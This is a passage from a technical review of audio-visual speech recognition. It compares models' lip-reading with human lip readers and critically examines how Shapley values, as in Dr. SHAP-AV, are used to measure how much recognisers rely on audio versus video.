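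Lin and Harte compared these scores with each word's error rate, the share of its occurrences that the model missed or replaced. A negative correlation means the model makes fewer errors on words that are easier to lip-read.

| Input | Auto-AVSR | AVEC |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | -0.097 | -0.173 |
| Both streams, -5 dB | -0.040 | -0.151 |
| Both streams, 0 dB | 0.055 | -0.150 |
| Both streams, 5 dB | 0.035 | -0.080 |

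When given both sound and video, Auto-AVSR shows no significant correlation at any noise level, which Lin and Harte read as a sign that it relies more on the sound. But it still depends on the video, since hiding a third of each word's lip movements raised its errors by about 70% in the same noise at 0 dB.

Both results can be right. If video halved the errors on every word, easy or hard, it would help substantially and still produce no correlation with MaFI. The correlation only measures whether the remaining errors follow the pattern of human lip reading. Comparing MaFI with the number of errors that video removes from each word would test the benefit of video more directly.

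Auto-AVSR also makes very few errors at 0 dB, so most words have an error rate at or near zero, which leaves little variation to explain. AVEC makes over four times as many errors, and this alone could make a correlation easier to detect. Even for AVEC, MaFI accounts for only about 2% of the variation in errors.

The sample is also small, since only 593 words in the LRS2 test set have MaFI scores, and Lin and Harte concentrated on those that occur more than six times. They report a significance level below 0.01 for Auto-AVSR's video-only correlation, but a two-sided test gives about 0.02 even with all 593 words. The occlusion test is better evidence that Auto-AVSR uses the video, since it changes the video and measures the effect.

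### Lip-reading models and human lip readers

A model can now beat people at lip-reading single words. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (June 2026) tested lip-reading models on 2,189 of the MaFI words. The large version of Auto-AVSR had a WER of 65%, against 83% for the human participants. The other models had WERs of 96% or more, partly because they sometimes wrote several words when the speaker had said one. Most of them still identified individual mouth shapes better than people did.

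From video alone, the large Auto-AVSR model can recognize some sounds that people can barely see. It identified 75% of the consonants /k/, /g/ and /ng/, compared with 33% for people. Its word errors had a correlation of only -0.24 with MaFI scores, compared with -0.69 for people. Since a model that uses only video can correlate weakly with MaFI, a weak correlation alone doesn't show that an audio-visual model doesn't use lip movements.

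Jain and Harte think the models mostly make up for unclear lip movements with language patterns learned in training. Across the four models, the correlation between errors and a word's frequency in the LRS3 training text averaged 0.35 in magnitude, compared with 0.22 for errors and MaFI. But words that occur often in the text also appear often in the training video, so the models have been trained on more examples of their lip movements as well as their spelling. The correlation cannot separate these two effects.

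They also built a text-only program that received the first three speech sounds of each word and guessed 41% of the words correctly, compared with 17% for people using silent video. This shows how much knowing a few sounds narrows down the possible words. The comparison favors the program, because silent video often leaves even the first sound uncertain, and for a word like "bat" three sounds are the whole word.

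A model that lip-reads single words or TED talks well may not benefit from video on other material. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested Auto-AVSR on GRID, a collection of six-word commands such as "place green at B 4 now". The model's lip-reading WER was 66.5%, compared with 19.1% on LRS3. Adding video to the clean sound raised its WER on GRID from 12.6% to 21.5%. The effective SNR gain here would be negative, because the model would need better sound with the video than without it to reach the same WER.

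In LombardGrid, a related collection, speakers heard loud noise through headphones, which made them speak up and exaggerate their lip movements, but the recorded sound was clean. Auto-AVSR's WER was 14.0% from sound alone and 11.6% with video from the front, a benefit that Jain and Harte attribute to the clearer lip movements. But the WER was still 11.9% when the sound was combined with video from the side, even though lip reading alone from that view had a WER of 92.5%. Perhaps the side view provides cues, such as when the mouth opens, that are useful only together with the sound. Or the audio-visual model, which its developers trained separately from the audio-only one, may handle this kind of speech better whatever the video contains. Testing the audio-visual model with blank video would help to distinguish these explanations.

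## Computing Shapley shares for audio and video

WER changes only when a word in the transcript changes. If video raises the probability of "bat" from 60% to 90%, the recogniser will probably write "bat" with or without the video, so comparing error rates shows no benefit. Shapley values can capture such changes because they are computed from the probabilities. They also account for how each stream's effect depends on whether the other is present.

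### Splitting the log-probability of one token

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule divides the payoff of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In the simplest version for speech, the players are the audio and video streams, and the payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to one token. This log-probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

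Suppose the decoder has written "she put the" and assigns these values to "bat":

| Streams present | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | -6 | 0.2% |
| Audio | -2 | 13.5% |
| Video | -4 | 1.8% |
| Both | -1 | 36.8% |

Together the streams raise the log-probability by 5, from -6 to -1. If audio comes first, it adds 4 (from -6 to -2) and video then adds 1. If video comes first, it adds 2 and audio then adds 3. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

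audio = (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5

video = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5

Audio therefore gets 70% of the total and video 30%. Ablation measures only what each stream contributes when it is added last. Removing audio from the pair loses 3 and removing video loses 1, which leaves 1 of the total of 5 unaccounted for.

The -6 includes the effect of what the decoder has learned about English, because it still has the words "she put the" as context when both streams are absent. The calculation divides only what the streams add to that baseline, which may be almost nothing for a word that the decoder can guess from context alone.

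All four log-probabilities come from the same trained model, as in the single-model version of ablation.

### The four axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, which Cappellazzo and colleagues list as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total change. Here 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference in every situation have equal values.
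- Null player: a player that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Shapley values are linear, and the log-probability of a transcript is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A researcher can therefore calculate Shapley values for each token and add them up to get the values for the whole transcript.

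Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, studied explanations that break a model's output into a base value plus one number for each input. They proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The base value and the numbers must add up to the output, absent inputs must get zero, and an input's number must never fall when the model changes in a way that leaves that input's contribution the same or larger.

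These proofs show how to divide a payoff but leave the choice of payoff open. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), researchers who treat each whole stream as a player typically use some measure of predictive performance. WER would also work. The recogniser in the earlier example has a WER of 12% from sound alone, 40% from video alone and 7% from both. If it writes nothing when it has neither, its WER in that case is 100%. Sound lowers the WER by 88 points when added first and by 33 when added after video, so its Shapley value is the average, 60.5 points. Video lowers the WER by 60 points when added first and by 5 when added after sound, so its Shapley value is 32.5 points.

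Those numbers measure how much each modality helps produce the correct transcript. Shapley values are therefore performance-agnostic only when the payoff doesn't depend on whether the transcript is correct. Cappellazzo and colleagues use such a payoff in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, where they divide the log-probability of whatever token the model emitted.

### When one stream is enough, or neither is

Suppose that either stream alone raises the log-probability of "bat" from -6 to -1, and that having both is no better. The stream added first contributes 5 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 2.5. If both streams are present, removing either one leaves the log-probability at -1.

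Ablation and Shapley values disagree here because they measure different things. Ablation gives each stream a score of zero, which correctly shows that the model can do without either one as long as it has the other. But it would be odd to conclude that neither stream contributed to the output. Shapley values split the credit equally because both streams have the same effect on the result.

The same equal split can arise for the opposite reason. In an extreme version of the case where two people talk at once, neither stream would help at all without the other:

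| | First example | Either stream is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stream | -6 | -6 | -6 |
| Audio only | -2 | -1 | -6 |
| Video only | -4 | -1 | -6 |
| Both streams | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Cost of removing audio | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cost of removing video | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value of audio | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value of video | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Interaction | -1 | -5 | 5 |

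An audio share of 50% can therefore occur both when the two streams duplicate each other and when each is useless without the other. The last row distinguishes these cases by giving the value with both streams, minus the value with audio alone, minus the value with video alone, plus the value with neither. A negative number means the streams overlap, and a positive number means they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

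Some recent work on other tasks reports this interaction alongside the Shapley values. *PI-MLLM* (2026) does so for the sound and pictures of "oddly satisfying" videos, in a model that predicts viewers' emotions. *Lluna* (2026) studies models that have to cope with missing inputs. In one of its tasks, subtitles have an average Shapley value of practically zero (-0.007) but positive interactions of about 0.029 with both audio and vision. A reader who saw only the Shapley value might have concluded that subtitles were irrelevant. *Dr. SHAP-AV* does not include an interaction term between audio and video.

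### From two streams to hundreds of features

Cappellazzo and colleagues treat each feature vector from the encoders as a player, rather than each whole stream. In recognisers built on a language model, the players are the audio and video tokens. For the four-second clip, Llama-AVSR has 50 audio tokens and 50 video tokens, so there are 100 players. This makes it possible to see which moments in the clip matter, as well as which stream.

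The payoff for output token t, given a subset C of the features (a "coalition"), is

fₜ(C) = log p(yₜ | features in C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token the model emitted with both streams present, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens it emitted before that. If the speaker said "bat" but the model wrote "mat", the calculation divides the log-probability of "mat". The instruction in a language model's prompt isn't a player either and stays in place throughout.

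The Shapley value of feature i for token t is

φᵢ,ₜ = Σ [ |C|! × (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] × [ fₜ(C ∪ {i}) − fₜ(C) ]

where N is the number of features and the sum runs over every subset C that does not contain i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when the features in C are already there. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two players, both weights are one half, and the formula reduces to the average in the first example.

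In theory, fₜ(C) should be the model's average prediction over all possible values of the absent features, given the features that are present. Nobody can calculate this for a speech recogniser. Lundberg and Lee discuss a series of approximations, including replacing absent features with their averages. Cappellazzo and colleagues replace them with zeros and run the decoder once, although zeros may be as unlike the model's training data here as they are in ablation.

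The sum is also far too long. A hundred features have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰, so in practice researchers draw random orders and average over those:

φᵢ,ₜ ≈ (1/M) Σ [ fₜ(Pₘ ∪ {i}) − fₜ(Pₘ) ]

Pₘ is the set of features that come before i in the m-th random order, and M is the number of orders.

### The algorithm step by step

For one clip, the procedure goes as follows. If the test involves noise, the experimenter mixes it into the sound before the first step.

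1. Transcribe the clip with both streams and save the emitted tokens.
2. Save the audio and video features at the point where the mask will go.
3. Set all the features to zero, feed the decoder the saved transcript and record the log-probability of each token given the ones before it.
4. Put all the audio and video features into one random order.
5. Restore the features one at a time in that order. After each step, record the log-probabilities again and assign the change in each token's log-probability to the feature just restored.
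6. Do the same with the order reversed.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new random orders and average the changes assigned to each feature.

The result is the Shapley matrix, which has a row for each input feature and a column for each output token. Because the transcript is fixed, one run of the decoder gives the log-probabilities of all its tokens, so longer transcripts do not require more runs.

Step 6 comes from the permutation method in SHAP, the software library that Cappellazzo and colleagues used. One forward and one reverse pass together require 2 × (N + 1) model runs. With two players, these passes cover every order, so the result is exact. With more players, the result is also exact if the players interact only in pairs, but there is no reason to expect that of a transformer.

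The sampled values always add up exactly to the total change in log-probability, because each pass goes from no features to all of them (SHAP, *Permutation explainer*). Checking the sum is therefore a good way to catch programming mistakes, but it can't show whether there were enough samples.

Cappellazzo and colleagues set M to 2,000, but their formula uses M for the number of orders and their text uses it for the number of sampled coalitions. It is probably the number of coalitions, because 2,000 forward-and-reverse passes with 100 features would take about 404,000 decoder runs for each test clip. If each run counts as one coalition, 2,000 runs are enough for nearly ten such passes with 100 features, or five with 200. Cappellazzo and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a different sampling method and got similar results. They used the permutation method for everything else because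 it was faster.

### Where the mask goes

Features clearly belong to either audio or video only until the model mixes the two streams, so where to mask them depends on the model's design.

| Recogniser | Position of the mask |
|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP, Omni-AVSR | After the projectors, on the tokens that enter the language model |
| Auto-AVSR | After the two encoders, before the small network that combines their outputs |
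| AV-HuBERT | Before the transformer that handles both streams |
| Whisper-Flamingo | On the audio and video features that the decoder retrieves by cross-attention |

Masking later in the model would give misleading results. For example, if DoubleHelix's audio vectors were masked just before the language model, the audio share would include the effect of any lip information they had picked up.

The positions in the table differ in how much processing comes before them. AV-HuBERT's sound has passed through only one linear layer, so zeroing a vector removes roughly the sound of that moment. Whisper's encoder has already spread information across time, so when one of its vectors is zeroed, its neighbours may still contain part of the same sound. This makes individual values harder to compare across models, but it matters less for the overall share, which adds up all the features in a stream.

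Whisper-Flamingo has two audio vectors for every video vector, so Cappellazzo and colleagues mask its audio vectors in pairs. Each player then covers 40 milliseconds of audio or video, and both streams have the same number of players.

Treating each pair of neighbouring audio vectors as one player reportedly prevents a bias towards the stream with the higher resolution. Such a bias can arise, for example, because the audio share ignores minus signs. If two neighbouring vectors contribute +0.3 and -0.1 and their effects simply add up, the pair counts as 0.2, but as separate players they would count as 0.4. The three recognisers built on language models don't need pairing because they already have equal numbers of audio and video tokens.

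### The audio share

The audio share, or A-SHAP, condenses the whole matrix into one number:

audio share = Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over audio features and all tokens / Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over all features and all tokens

The video share is one minus the audio share. An audio share above 0.5 means that the model relies more on audio than on video. Cappellazzo and colleagues call this analysis Global SHAP.

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so negative values count as positive. A video frame has a negative value for "bat" if it lowers that token's log-probability, perhaps because the mouth looks more open than it should for a /b/. Cappellazzo and colleagues use absolute values because they want to know how strongly each feature affects the output, regardless of direction.

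Suppose two audio features have values of +3 and +0.5 for a token, and two video features have values of +2 and -0.5. The signed values add up to 3.5 for audio and 1.5 for video, which gives a 70% audio share, as in the first example. With absolute values, the video total is 2.5 and the audio share drops to 3.5 / 6, or 58%. The absolute values add up to 6, although the log-probability rose by only 5. So the efficiency axiom holds for the signed values in the matrix but not for the absolute values used to compute the audio share, and a share of 58% doesn't mean that audio accounts for 58% of the rise.

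### Shares by stage and alignment in time

One number for a whole clip can hide changes along the way. A model might depend on the video for the first few words and then switch to the sound. For the analysis that they call Generative SHAP, Cappellazzo and colleagues divide the output tokens into windows, each with the same percentage of the transcript, and calculate the audio share separately for each window:

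audio share in window w = Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over audio features and tokens in w / Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over all features and tokens in w

The analysis used five windows and only the 20 longest clips, each about six seconds, because short transcripts would leave too few tokens per window. Each window's shares are computed from all the input features, including sounds and lip movements from elsewhere in the clip.

The audio share can rise from one window to the next because the audio values grow or because the video values shrink. If later words are easier to guess from context, both may shrink, and the share then depends on which shrinks faster. Publishing the sums of the audio and video values along with the share would show which of these happened.

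Temporal Alignment SHAP concerns timing. It tests whether early parts of the input mainly affect early parts of the transcript, as one would expect in speech recognition. Cappellazzo and colleagues convert positions to percentages, divide each stream's features into K groups by time and the output tokens into W groups, and calculate

H(k, w) = Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over features in group k and tokens in group w / Σ |φⱼ,ₜ| over features in group k and all tokens

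H(k, w) is the proportion of a feature group's total effect that falls on one group of tokens, so each row of the grid adds up to one. If the first third of the audio acts mainly on the first third of the tokens, the row might be 0.7, 0.2, 0.1. If timing made no difference, each value would be about 0.33. Good alignment appears as a bright diagonal when the grid is plotted as a heatmap. The heatmaps use ten feature groups and ten token groups, and a simpler plot divides the features into early, middle and late.

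A perfect diagonal is unlikely even for a model with perfect timing, because speech isn't spread evenly over a clip. If a speaker waits a second before speaking, the first few tokens correspond to features well after the 0% mark. Because every row adds up to one, the grid shows where a stream's effect falls but not how large it is, so a stream that barely affects the output could still produce a clear diagonal.

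### How the method came from images and text to speech

The audio share derives from *MM-SHAP*, a score that Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) developed to measure how much models that combine pictures and language use each. They argued that accuracy was unsuitable for this purpose. If a model gives a wrong answer both with and without the picture, its accuracy doesn't change, but it may have used the picture and drawn the wrong conclusion. The change from "hat" to "mat" is a similar case in speech.

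Parcalabescu and Frank's second objection concerns models that judge whether a caption fits a picture. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model reports a mismatch. It will probably report one for a blank picture too, so removing the picture doesn't lower accuracy even though the model used it. Earlier studies based on accuracy had reached opposite conclusions about whether such models depend more on text or on images, and Parcalabescu and Frank thought the use of accuracy was one reason.

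They treated words or word pieces and square image patches as the players. They replaced absent text with a mask symbol and absent patches with zeros, then added up the absolute Shapley values for each type of input. They cut the image into more, smaller patches when the text was longer, to keep the numbers of text and image players roughly equal. Of the six models they scored, CLIP was balanced, LXMERT relied more on images, and four versions of ALBEF relied more on text.

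These models produced a single output per example. For models that write sentences, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, calculated a Shapley value for every pair of input and output tokens. They divided each output token's values by the sum of their absolute values, so that every output token had the same weight. Then they averaged the signed values over the output tokens before taking absolute values.

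*Dr. SHAP-AV*, by Cappellazzo and colleagues, builds on this approach, but its formula has no such normalisation and takes absolute values at the start. Suppose audio and video have values of 4 and 1 for one token, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the next. In *Dr. SHAP-AV* the audio share is 4.2 / 6, or 70%. With every token weighted equally, it is the average of 80% and 20%, or 50%. *Dr. SHAP-AV* therefore gives more weight to tokens whose probability depends heavily on the input, and less to those that the decoder can predict from context. That seems reasonable for speech recognition, where words like "of" and "the" often need little evidence, but it means that shares from the two methods aren't comparable.

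Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied the method to audio. They asked two models multiple-choice questions about pieces of music, saved each model's answer and measured how masking changed the scores of its tokens. They masked sound by setting short stretches of the raw recording to zero, rather than the encoder's vectors, because neighbouring vectors could have retained traces of the masked sound. They used as many stretches as there were text tokens.

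The more accurate model used the sound less. Without an example question in the prompt, Qwen-Audio got 47% right with an audio share of 0.21, and MU-LLaMA got 32% right with a share of 0.47. Correct and incorrect answers also had similar shares. The questions may partly explain this, since other researchers had found that language models did equally well on them without any sound. Despite its low share, Qwen-Audio did not ignore the music. When it correctly answered that a piece contained a bell, the stretches of sound with the highest positive values for the word "bell" included the one where it rings.

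In all these earlier studies, one of the two players was text that the user supplied. Speech recognition has no such text apart from a fixed instruction, and the words the model has already written are part of every coalition. Cappellazzo and colleagues also extended the method to decoders that receive sound and lip movements through cross-attention, whereas the earlier work on generated text covered only language models that take all their input as one sequence. Because they can add noise to the sound without changing the video, they can make one player less informative by a known amount and see whether its share falls.

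## Settings that change a Shapley share

Two researchers could calculate the audio share of the same recogniser on the same clip and get quite different numbers. Shapley's axioms leave each of them to choose what replaces an absent feature, how to combine positive and negative Shapley values, and how many random orders to draw.

### What replaces an absent feature

Replacing absent features with zeros takes less computation than the conditional expectation in the definition, which averages over all the values those features could take. Zeros also contain no speech, whereas features from another clip would introduce that clip's words. But a model's output can be erratic on inputs unlike its training data, and Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics warn in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that explanations based on such inputs are sensitive to this erratic behaviour. A zeroed token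 also differs from a missing one because, in Llama-AVSR, it still occupies a place in the language model's input and can still receive attention weight.

The exact conditional expectation would cause a different problem. It can give the video a positive Shapley value even in a recogniser that ignores the video, because lip movements reveal something about the sound. When only the video is present, the calculation averages the model's output over all the sounds that could accompany those lip movements. If the lips close just before the vowel, most of those sounds begin with /p/, /b/ or /m/, so the average output for "bat" goes up. Using the same replacement values, whether zeros or averages, regardless of which other features are present avoids this problem.

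### Whether zeros affect every model equally

Cappellazzo and colleagues acknowledge that masking with zeros may not match the definition. They argue that the trends should still reflect real differences in how models use the streams, because they compare relative shares and mask all models in the same way in all conditions.

Comparing Shapley shares across models this way works only if zeros distort every model's output to a similar degree, which is doubtful because the models were trained differently. AV-HuBERT's pre-training included blanked streams, but Llama-AVSR and Auto-AVSR were never trained on them. Omni-AVSR was trained with the absent stream's tokens left out rather than zeroed, so zeroed tokens are probably unlike its training data too.

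In the earlier two-stream example, the log-probability of "bat" was -6 with neither stream, -2 with audio, -4 with video and -1 with both, and the audio share was 70%. Suppose a second recogniser has the same values except that video alone gives -6, because it gains nothing from video when the audio is blank. Audio's Shapley value is then (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 and video's is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which makes the audio share 90%. The two recognisers behave identically whenever there is sound, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from an input that would occur only if the microphone failed.

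Masking individual features, as Cappellazzo and colleagues do, makes this extreme case rare. In a random order of 50 audio and 50 video tokens, the chance that the first ten are all video is about 0.06%, so the model almost never has much video without any sound. It mostly receives both streams with scattered gaps. Models may also differ in how well they handle gaps, and AV-HuBERT may have an advantage because its pre-training masked segments of the input.

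The published shares don't follow the pattern of the ablation test. Auto-AVSR fails almost completely without sound, yet its audio share in clean speech, about 57%, is the lowest of the six models. A model's share therefore doesn't simply reflect how little blank audio it received in training. Measuring how much the zeros matter would require repeating the calculation with another replacement, such as average features, and checking whether the models keep their order. Cappellazzo and colleagues report results only for zeros.

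Their defence is more convincing when they compare one model at different noise levels. The weights and the zeros stay the same, so differences in training can't explain a change in the share. The distortion could still vary with the noise, but there is less reason to expect that.

### When the reference decides the result

A medical study shows how much a Shapley share can depend on the reference, which is the input or average prediction that Shapley values start from. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) trained models to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The models used six types of evidence, including brain scans, spinal fluid tests and cognitive tests. Kamalov hid up to four types and calculated what share of the total absolute Shapley value still went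 to them. Ideally this share would be zero, because the model had no information from the hidden types.

Kamalov compared five ways of filling the gaps, using two references: the prediction for an input made entirely of training averages, and the average prediction over a sample of training participants.

| What the model receives for a hidden test | Share of hidden tests, average input (%) | Share of hidden tests, participant sample (%) |
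|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Training average and a "missing" flag | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Nothing (token removed) | 19.0 | 13.1 |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Several plausible values | 20.7 | 22.6 |

Filling in the training average gets a perfect score with the first reference and ranks second worst with the other, while the remaining four methods keep their order. The perfect score is an artefact because the filled-in value is identical to the reference value, so swapping them changes nothing and the Shapley value is zero whatever the model does.

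Kamalov randomly dropped whole tests when training the models that received no token or a learned placeholder. Hidden tests still got 13 to 20% of the total, and changing the reference reduced their share by almost a third. The choice of reference evidently still matters for models trained with missing input.

The same artefact could occur in speech recognition. If a researcher simulates a failed camera by setting the video features to zero, and also uses zeros for masking, the video share will be exactly zero, even if the blank video badly disrupts the transcript.

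Another option is to tailor the reference to each input. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify an image together with a text. It uses generative models to make small edits to both until the predicted class changes, then restores the original image or text and measures how much the score of the original class recovers. The edits are more realistic than zeros, and a person can inspect them. But the result depends on the search rules, the search took 45 to 71 seconds per input, and an original image may not fit an edited text.

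If the spoken word is "bat" and the reference is a clip of the speaker saying "mat", the lip movements would be nearly the same, so restoring the original video would change very little and audio would get almost all the credit. With "cat" as the reference, the lip movements would differ and video could get a substantial share. Both results would be correct, because the first measures what favours "bat" over "mat" and the second what favours "bat" over "cat". With zeros as the reference, the alternative to "bat" is much less clear.

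### Positive and negative values that cancel

Suppose two audio features have Shapley values of +2.0 and -1.8, and two video features have values of +0.6 each. If we sum the absolute values, audio's share is 3.8 out of 5.0, or 76%. But if we keep the signs, audio adds only 0.2 to the log-probability, while video adds 1.2, which is 86% of the total rise of 1.4.

Values like these could arise when babble covers part of a word. One stretch of sound might greatly raise the probability of "bat", while another, where a background voice is loud, lowers it almost as much. The audio share of 76% is then a reasonable measure of how strongly individual stretches of sound affect the output, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which stream made the model more confident in its transcript.

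The more the positive and negative values cancel, the further the total used to calculate the shares is from the payoff. In this example, that total is 5.0, more than three times the actual rise of 1.4. Shapley's proof that there is only one fair division applies only to dividing the 1.4.

Keeping the signs can produce shares below 0% or above 100%. If audio contributes +3 and video -2, the total is 1, so audio's share is 300% and video's is -200%. When the two contributions nearly cancel, a tiny change in either can make the percentages enormous. Adding up the signed values within each stream before taking absolute values keeps the shares between 0 and 100%. In the first example, this gives audio 14% but hides its large positive and negative values.

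The simplest remedy is to report each stream's positive and negative totals beside its share. Absolute values hide both the direction of an effect and any cancellation between positive and negative values, so Hasić and colleagues use them only for display and keep the signed values for analysis.

The number of features in each stream affects the audio share even when no Shapley value is negative. Suppose the log-probability of a token rises by 6, but only when the model has all its input. With one audio feature and one video feature, each gets a Shapley value of 3. If the same audio is split into two features, all three features are equally necessary and get 2 each, so the audio share rises from 50% to 67%. This is another reason to give both streams the same number of features.

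### Sampling error that does not average out

Drawing a limited number of random orders adds an error to every Shapley value. The estimates are unbiased, so errors above and below the true value balance out over many repetitions, but their absolute values are biased. If the true value is 0 and two estimates are +0.1 and -0.1, the estimates average 0 but their absolute values average 0.1.

An invented example shows how much this can change a share. Suppose there are equal numbers of audio and video features, every audio feature has a true value of 0, and every video feature has a true value of 0.1. The true audio share is 0%. Now suppose every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an estimate with true value μ and standard deviation σ, the expected absolute value is

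σ × √(2/π) × exp(−μ² / 2σ²) + μ × [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to about 0.080 for an audio feature and 0.117 for a video feature. With many features, the expected audio share is therefore about 0.080 / 0.197, or 41%.

Halving the error takes four times as many sampled orders. In this example, four times as many would reduce the estimated audio share to 28%, and sixteen times as many to 17%. When audio and video have equal numbers of features and equal errors, the bias moves the share towards 50%, so a model that relies mainly on one of them looks more balanced than it is.

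The example doesn't apply to a stream that the model ignores. Each feature in that stream contributes exactly zero in every order, so its estimate has no error. The example requires audio features that sometimes raise the log-probability and sometimes lower it, depending on which other features are present. This is plausible in babble noise, but the size of the resulting bias in published shares is unknown. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that smaller samples gave more variable results, particularly at low SNR, where the bias would also be largest.

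### How many orders a clip gets

The size of the error depends partly on M, which is 2,000 in *Dr. SHAP-AV*. M probably counts model runs rather than random orders, since the corresponding setting for the other sampling method counts model runs in the SHAP documentation, with a default of 2,048 plus twice the number of features.

If M does count model runs, a six-second clip gets very few complete forward-and-reverse passes:

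| Recognisers | Features | Runs per pass | Complete passes in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP, Omni-AVSR | 150 | 302 | 6 |
| AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo | 300 | 602 | 3 |

Each pass measures a feature's effect twice, so each Shapley value averages about 12 measurements in the first group and 6 in the second. If M instead counts passes, the first group would need 604,000 runs for the same clip. The first group's sampling error would then be about 18 times smaller, and the bias would hardly matter.

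ModelOriented's (2025) R package for Shapley values arranges the orders so that each feature comes first once in a full set of passes. With 150 features, a full set takes roughly 45,000 runs. The package's *permshap* function reports standard errors and keeps sampling until the values are precise enough. The permutation method in SHAP also has an option for error bounds.

A fixed number of runs gives short clips more passes than long ones. For the recognisers built on language models, a two-second clip would get 19 passes instead of 6. If sampling bias were large, shares for longer clips should therefore tend to be closer to 50%. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that Whisper-Flamingo's audio share in clean speech falls from 75% to 69% as clips get longer, as the bias would predict. In noise, however, it falls from 42% to 33%, further from 50%. Sampling bias can't easily explain the drop in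 noise, although it could be hiding an even larger one.

Agreement between two sampling methods makes a fault in one of them less likely, but it can't rule out a bias common to both, so it doesn't confirm that the shares are reliable, as Cappellazzo and colleagues take it to do. Such a bias can arise because both methods estimate the same quantities with some error, and the audio share uses the absolute values of those estimates. In the invented example, two methods with the same amount of error would both give 41%. Averaging over 1,321 test clips would bring their results even closer together by removing random differences, but it would leave the bias.

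A better check would be to repeat the calculation on some of the clips with 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 runs. Bias would move the average share steadily in one direction as the number of runs increases, while random error would move it unpredictably.

### A test with a known answer

Hasić and colleagues tested several attribution methods on classifiers whose dependence on each modality they knew. Each input combined a picture of a digit with text containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to predict a label from the picture and another to predict a label from the text. A good method should give the picture nearly all the credit in the first classifier and almost none in the second.

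| Method | Picture's share, picture classifier (%) | Picture's share, text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 | 35.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1 | 51.6 |
| InterSHAP | 91.2 | 2.0 |

MM-SHAP, from which the audio share derives, ranked the picture first for only 28% of the picture classifier's inputs. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features in a different way, but its shares were also close to an even split. InterSHAP, which treats the whole picture and the whole text as players and gives their interaction a separate share, came much closer to the right answer for both classifiers.

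Adding up the absolute values of many noisy estimates would be expected to keep shares near the middle. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since masking parts of the irrelevant input may also have disturbed the classifiers. It also doesn't show that shares for speech recognisers are wrong by a similar amount. A similar test for speech would need a recogniser deliberately trained to depend on one stream.

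### Settings to report

Readers need the following details to interpret or reproduce an audio share:

- what replaced absent features, at which layer, and whether the model received such input in training
- the share with at least one other replacement
- the number of audio and video features per clip, and any grouping
- the payoff, including whether it uses emitted or reference tokens
- the point at which the calculation takes absolute values, and each stream's positive and negative totals
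- the number of model runs and complete passes per clip
- the standard errors, and the share with a larger number of runs

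## What Shapley shares show as the audio gets noisier

If the audio share measures how much a recogniser depends on sound, it should fall as noise covers more of the speech, since the video stays the same. Cappellazzo and colleagues tested this by adding noise in steps, from clean speech down to -10 dB. The share fell clearly for five of the six recognisers but was still about 40% in the worst noise. They call this a persistent audio bias, assuming that a well-adapted recogniser would depend on sound much less.

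### Results on LRS3 and LRS2

Cappellazzo and colleagues calculated Shapley shares for all six recognisers on the LRS3 test set, and also on LRS2 for the four with an available LRS2 version. They used babble as the added noise.

On LRS3, every recogniser except Auto-AVSR had an audio share of 63–73% in clean speech and 38–46% at -10 dB. The shares of Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT fell the most, by 30 to 34 points, while those of the three recognisers built on language models fell by 19 to 25. Most of Whisper-Flamingo's drop came below 0 dB, where its share fell from 66% to 40%. AV-HuBERT's share fell more gradually over the whole range, and Auto-AVSR's stayed at about 57%.

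The audio shares on LRS2, in percent, were:

| SNR | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR | Whisper-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.4 | 59.9 | 56.5 | 94.7 |
| 10 dB | 64.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 94.5 |
| 5 dB | 63.3 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 94.2 |
| 0 dB | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 93.1 |
| -5 dB | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 90.2 |
| -10 dB | 46.0 | 42.7 | 55.3 | 88.3 |

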